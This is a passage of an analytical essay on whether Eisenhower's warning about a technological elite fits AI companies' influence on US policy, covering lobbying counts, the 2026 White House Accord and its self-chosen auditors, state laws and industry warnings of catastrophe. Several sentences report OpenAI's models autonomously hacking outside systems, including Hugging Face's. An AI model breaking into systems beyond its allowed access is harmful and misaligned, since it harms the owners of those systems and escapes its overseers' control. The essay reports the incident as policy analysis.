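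DeSantis's "hijacked" is stronger than Eisenhower's "captive". A hijacker takes control on purpose, while Eisenhower told reporters the next morning that some of these abuses could come about "unwittingly". But DeSantis did mention the growth of government funding for research, and his description of statesmanship as harmonizing society's competing interests is close to Eisenhower's "to mold, to balance, and to integrate".

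Of all these readings, the one about COVID-19 fits the wording best. Governments made sweeping decisions on the advice of scientists whose claims most officials could not check, and federal money supported much of the research. The evidence about whom Eisenhower meant supports this reading less, since salaried health officials are more like the science advisers he admired than like missile salesmen. DeSantis also boasted that Florida had "heeded Ike's admonition" and gone its own way. If so, policy in Florida was not captive to a scientific elite.

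Some of these writers also applied the warning to technology companies. RealClearHistory's *Eisenhower Was Prescient* (2021) says the elite gained enormous powers from both the pandemic and the spread of social media. Papadopoulos cited the big platforms' actions against "a sitting president" as proof of the elite's strength. The phrase was beginning to refer to corporations rather than advisers, and it became less precise. A company that suspends a politician's account is using its own power, which may be worrying but does not make public policy captive to experts.

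DeSantis has since become a prominent critic of the AI industry. Bloomberg Government's *DeSantis Amplifies Warning on ‘Real Perils’ of AI, Data Centers* (2026) reports that he used his last state-of-the-state address to call for regulation, against President Trump's effort to stop states from acting. He has used Eisenhower's warning about the elite in public, but on AI he seems to prefer his own words. He said in Jacksonville, according to Florida Politics, that Florida could not "turn the reins over to a bunch of tech overlords".

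### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, defended the AI industry by adapting Eisenhower's other phrase, "military-industrial complex". He blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", "doomer" being slang for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, explains that Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that favor strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development. Weiss-Blatt traces more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. She names Open Philanthropy, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's organization, as by far the largest donor.

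Sacks also cited a poll in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. He attributed the difference to "propaganda money", but the difference alone can't establish its cause. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, raised a stronger objection. He told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, not the extinction risks that the donors discuss. If the donors' money had shaped American opinion, one would expect the public to share their main fear. Open Philanthropy replied that it supports nonpartisan work on the risks because it wants AI's benefits too.

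The phrase hardly works as a version of the military-industrial complex, because it describes donors and nonprofits with no government department and no contracts to win. Sacks's charge is closer to the second warning. He said that people who claim special insight into a technical danger were frightening the country into their preferred policy, and York had said much the same about the technologists after Sputnik. But York's technologists were promoting expensive weapons, while many of the groups on Weiss-Blatt's map want governments to slow AI down. Sacks had also come from the technology business, favored light regulation and advised the President, so a critic could have applied the second warning to him at least as easily.

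### What the shortened quotation leaves out

Eisenhower introduced the elite as "the equal and opposite danger" to a government whose money dominates scholars. Quotations that start after those words, as the one in TechRadar's headline does, leave out the first danger, and readers may supply the wrong one. *Eisenhower's Farewell Address* (2025), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, introduces the speech as a call for balance between the military-industrial complex and the scientific-technological elite, as if the second were a counterweight to the first. A commenter pointed out that Eisenhower wanted the public to keep both in check.

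The short version also turns a warning about dependence into a complaint about scientists, though Eisenhower spoke in the same sentence of holding research in respect, "as we should". It leaves out the link between the elite and government money as well. The National Association of Scholars, a conservative academic group, keeps this link when it criticizes federally funded science. It argues first that money displaces curiosity, then that the elite is now "deeply entrenched". This reading is one-sided, but it uses both halves of the passage.

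Eisenhower's warning is harder to apply to AI companies once the missing sentence is restored. The federal government funded most American research in 1961. In 2021, according to figures Chesterman collects, it spent $1.5 billion on academic AI research outside defense, and Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone. By 2022 industry was releasing all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford University tracked. About 70 percent of new AI PhDs now go into industry, compared with 20 percent two decades ago. AI scholars therefore have more reason to worry about company money than about federal money. Eisenhower's phrase "the power of money" could include private donors, but every sentence around it is about the government.

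If the government took over AI research and employed the experts itself, it would invite the other danger Eisenhower named in the same passage, that federal employment and money could come to dominate the nation's scholars. Someone who has read only the warning about the elite might see a government takeover as the solution.

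## Does the warning fit AI companies' influence on policy?

The dispute over nuclear tests suggests that experts can capture a policy when three conditions hold: the decision depends on technical judgements that outsiders cannot easily check, the people who supply those judgements gain from the outcome, and the government has no rival source of advice. All three held for Strauss's group until Eisenhower brought PSAC into the White House after Sputnik. The same conditions can be used to judge AI companies' influence on policy.

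A company has influence when officials listen to it, share its aims or fear its money, but it has captured a policy only when officials adopt that policy because they cannot judge the company's claims and have nobody else to ask.

### Lobbying and campaign money

The consumer group Public Citizen has published the fullest count of AI lobbyists. In *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched federal lobbying disclosures from 2020 through 2025 and found that 3,570 people, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, lobbied on AI at least once in 2025, up from 11 percent in 2022. The count includes anyone whose filings mentioned AI, self-driving vehicles or data centers even once, and these people also lobby on many other issues. It therefore shows how widely interest in AI has spread, but not how much money or effort went into lobbying on it.

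Much of that interest comes from outside the AI industry. The US Chamber of Commerce hired the most AI lobbyists, 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Intuit, which sells tax software, hired 51, more than Amazon. Hospitals, banks, manufacturers and arms companies also hired lobbyists, and companies that buy AI may want different rules from companies that sell it.

Congress hears mostly from business. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of lobbyist hirings when Tanglis and O'Grady counted each hiring separately, so that a lobbyist with five clients counted five times. Unions, universities and advocacy groups shared the rest. This is relevant to whether legislators have a rival source of advice, because the people best placed to contradict a company's lobbyist are badly outnumbered.

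Tanglis and O'Grady go further and write that the surge in lobbying "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Their data show that lobbying grew while Congress passed no major law on AI, which is consistent with that claim but doesn't establish it. House Speaker Mike Johnson has given another explanation. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Johnson said in September 2026 that technological progress and a lack of consensus had "rendered obsolete" the principles of the House's own task force on AI. If legislators really can't keep up with the people who build the technology, that is closer to what Eisenhower feared than lobbying is. But a Speaker who didn't want a law would also have a reason to give this explanation.

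Some influence never appears in lobbying disclosures. Rich Glick, a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, has a consulting firm that represents the Data Center Coalition, a trade group. The firm represents it in rule-making at the organization that runs the wholesale electricity market for all or part of 13 states. Glick's move resembles those of the retired officers Jack Raymond counted at arms companies in 1961. The industry gains from his knowledge of how the rules work, but the commission still has its own experts on electricity.

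AI companies and their leaders also spend money on elections, sometimes on opposing sides. Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supports candidates who favor light regulation. Public First Action, which has received money from Anthropic, supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Data Center Coalition, which hired lobbyists to approach the White House in 2025. Officials may therefore hear the two companies disagree about safety but not about data centers.

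### The White House Accord

Safety is where AI companies come closest to meeting the tests, and the best recent example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The signers were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. In a one-page document, they promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, give their safety staff enough authority, bring in outside evaluators, and have an independent committee of each board review the results. Trump called the promises "morally binding", but nobody announced any means of enforcing them.

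The Accord followed what Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. OpenAI's models had hacked into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On the day of the signing, the public learned from a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal warnings months earlier. An outside expert could have studied the finished model, but could not have known what OpenAI's staff had found or how its executives had responded.

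Trump has come closer than most officials to describing the dependence Eisenhower warned about. He gave the difficulty of checking AI models as a reason to leave that job to the companies. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters. "They're very complex." He praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch misuse.

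The companies also have a great deal to gain. According to Basu, Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A rule that delayed a new model by some months could cost either company a lot of money. Unlike York's missile salesmen, who needed the government to buy something, an AI company can profit if the government does nothing.

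On 3 December the White House published deadlines for the promises. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

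Under this arrangement each company writes the standards for its own models, then chooses and pays the auditor who checks them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord does not specify who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep its promise even if it hired the firm that helped design its controls, or agreed on a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would profit from strict rules about who is qualified. But Tom Wheeler (2026), a former telecommunications regulator who does not sell audits, makes much the same complaint in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objecting that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

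Others are more favorable. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the commitment in many ways a positive step that could lead to a standard for self-regulation. The six companies may go on to form a self-regulatory body, which could at least hold them all to one standard instead of six private ones, and would have the expertise that Congress lacks. Whether it could act as a check would depend on who appointed its staff and whether it could publish findings that its members disliked.

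Even so, the Accord is weaker evidence of capture than it first appears, because Trump seems to have got a policy he had long favored, whereas Strauss's group kept Eisenhower from one he wanted. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says he removed his predecessor's AI policies immediately on returning to office and lists a 2025 plan to get rid of "onerous regulations". In May 2026 he postponed signing an order on AI oversight because he feared it might weaken America's technological lead. A president with these views might have chosen voluntary promises even if his own experts could have examined every model. His remark about complexity may have been a justification for the decision rather than the reason he made it.

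### Whom else can the government ask?

A form of the post Eisenhower created for Killian still exists in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, whose director, Michael Kratsios, attended the meeting that produced the December deadlines. But to answer the AI companies as PSAC answered Strauss, the government needs people who can test the companies' models themselves.

In June 2026 Trump signed a version of the order he had postponed. It allows the government to examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release (Newsday, 2026). That could give officials their own evidence, which Eisenhower did not get from Strauss. But participation is voluntary, so a company with something to hide could decline.

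The Commerce Department also has a testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November the Associated Press, citing unnamed sources, reported that a White House office had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. PBS News carried the story as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), which describes CAISSI as an independent division of the department.

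PSAC also reported to the White House, but its members were outside scientists, many of whom had careers to return to if the President disliked their advice. CAISI's staff are government employees. If they soften a finding to suit the White House, Congress, the public and eventually the President lose a source of advice that is independent of the companies. The threat to independent advice would then come from the government itself, which Eisenhower also feared.

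AI companies provide some of the rivalry that Strauss prevented. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing the development of the most advanced models. He signed the Accord but told reporters it was only "a start" and that ways of dealing with AI's "very real risks" were still under discussion. At the same event, Nvidia's Jensen Huang saw no conflict between innovation and safety. Officials can therefore often hear the case against a company's position from a competitor with equal expertise.

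Eisenhower had no such choice before Sputnik. But rivalry between companies doesn't fully replace independent advice. Competitors have their own reasons to exaggerate or conceal, and none can inspect another's unreleased models or internal emails. They are also likely to agree wherever they share an interest, as with data centers.

State governments have regulated AI companies without waiting for the federal government. In December 2025, Trump signed an order against what the White House calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" of state laws. Tanglis and O’Grady note that Senator Ted Cruz had already failed to get a similar measure through Congress. California, New York and Illinois have nonetheless passed laws on large AI developers. California's has been in force since January 2026 and requires companies to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's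 comparable law takes effect in January 2027. From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits, which the Accord leaves voluntary.

These laws are evidence against the idea that AI companies have captured policy in general. They also show that legislators can regulate an AI company without understanding its models, by requiring disclosure and audits, much as they do with banks. The laws are limited, since a published safety framework still contains the company's own account of its risks. Duball also observes that most state efforts cover narrower subjects, such as chatbots and automated decisions.

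Courts offer another way to get information that the companies control. A class action in California accuses OpenAI of breaking computer-crime law in the Hugging Face incident and argues that the company is not excused because its models acted autonomously. If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs can ask a judge to order the company to produce documents. This process is slow and starts only after the harm, but it doesn't depend on the company's willingness to share information.

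### Who pays for the research?

The federal government paid for most American research in 1961, but private capital now pays for most AI development. In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, its program to use AI in scientific research. Two months later, OpenAI was seeking $30 billion in a single funding round. The two sums are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's money will also pay for things other than research and the Genesis Mission is only one federal program. But more careful accounting is unlikely to reverse such a large gap.

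Eisenhower's fear that federal money would dominate scholars therefore applies less to AI, but his fear of dependence on experts may apply more. A government that pays for research can ask to see the results, set conditions and move the money elsewhere, but when it buys a finished product from a private company, it has less say over how the company makes it and may learn less about it. The Genesis Mission relies on these companies. E&E News' *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives* reports that more than a dozen firms, including Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed memorandums agreeing to help with it. In return, the government can offer its data, which the program opens to universities and industry, but it needs private models and chips to make full use of that data.

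The government's reliance on AI companies has not so far made it obedient to them. In early 2026 it clashed with Anthropic over military use of the company's models, after Anthropic refused to lift its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government also restricted access to some new models that year. Turning against Anthropic was probably easier because other companies sold comparable models, so the clash is better evidence that the government can oppose one supplier than that it can do without all of them.

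### Are the warnings of catastrophe self-serving?

The technologists York described gained their power by frightening people, so it matters how one reads the AI companies' own warnings. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. Few outsiders could check such a claim, and these signers' own companies would have to deal with the risk.

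AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated decision-making, regards these warnings as a strategy. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the American cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. He argues that the AI companies' approach is new because they draw attention to a possible future catastrophe, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and suggest that only they can control the technology.

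His main evidence is a sequence of events in Europe. Before 2023, he writes, official documents on the risks of AI never mentioned the collapse of society. In September 2023, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the words of the May statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. He says she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, some months later. He also notes that executives who had called for a pause in March 2023 kept building models.

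The order of events suggests a link, but it doesn't show that fear of extinction led von der Leyen to weaken the law. Lobbying over costs and competitiveness could have produced the same result. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives agreed on a plan, and thinks they more likely saw that the message worked and kept using it. He also attributes the May statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published it, and many independent researchers signed it. The claim that AI could cause extinction could be true even if it suits the companies, and researchers with nothing to sell also believe it.

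Tanglis and O'Grady, who are just as critical of the industry, draw the opposite conclusion from the same statement. They think regulating a technology that might cause extinction "would seem like a no-brainer", and treat the executives' signatures as a reason to act. Other people alarmed by the risks want much more than voluntary rules. In their Center for AI Safety newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a campaign called Team Human that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. If the companies spread the fear to avoid regulation, they have also helped recruit people who want strict regulation.

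The warnings have also hurt some of the companies. Amodei's have made him, in Basu's words, a "MAGA bogeyman", at a time when his company needed the administration's goodwill. Anthropic also told investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The prospectus is weaker evidence of sincerity, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The hacking incidents of 2026 showed that autonomous models pose at least one kind of danger, though they are far from proving that AI could end civilization.

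The remedies that AI executives propose for the dangers they describe are a better guide than their motives, which outsiders can't determine. York's salesmen described a Soviet threat and then offered to sell the answer. An AI company does the same if it describes a grave danger and concludes that the government should trust it to manage the problem or help it build faster than China. Its case is different if it asks for outside inspection or for limits that would bind its own models. Even then, officials would need independent advice on the details, because a company can ask for rules that it could easily meet but its smaller rivals could not.
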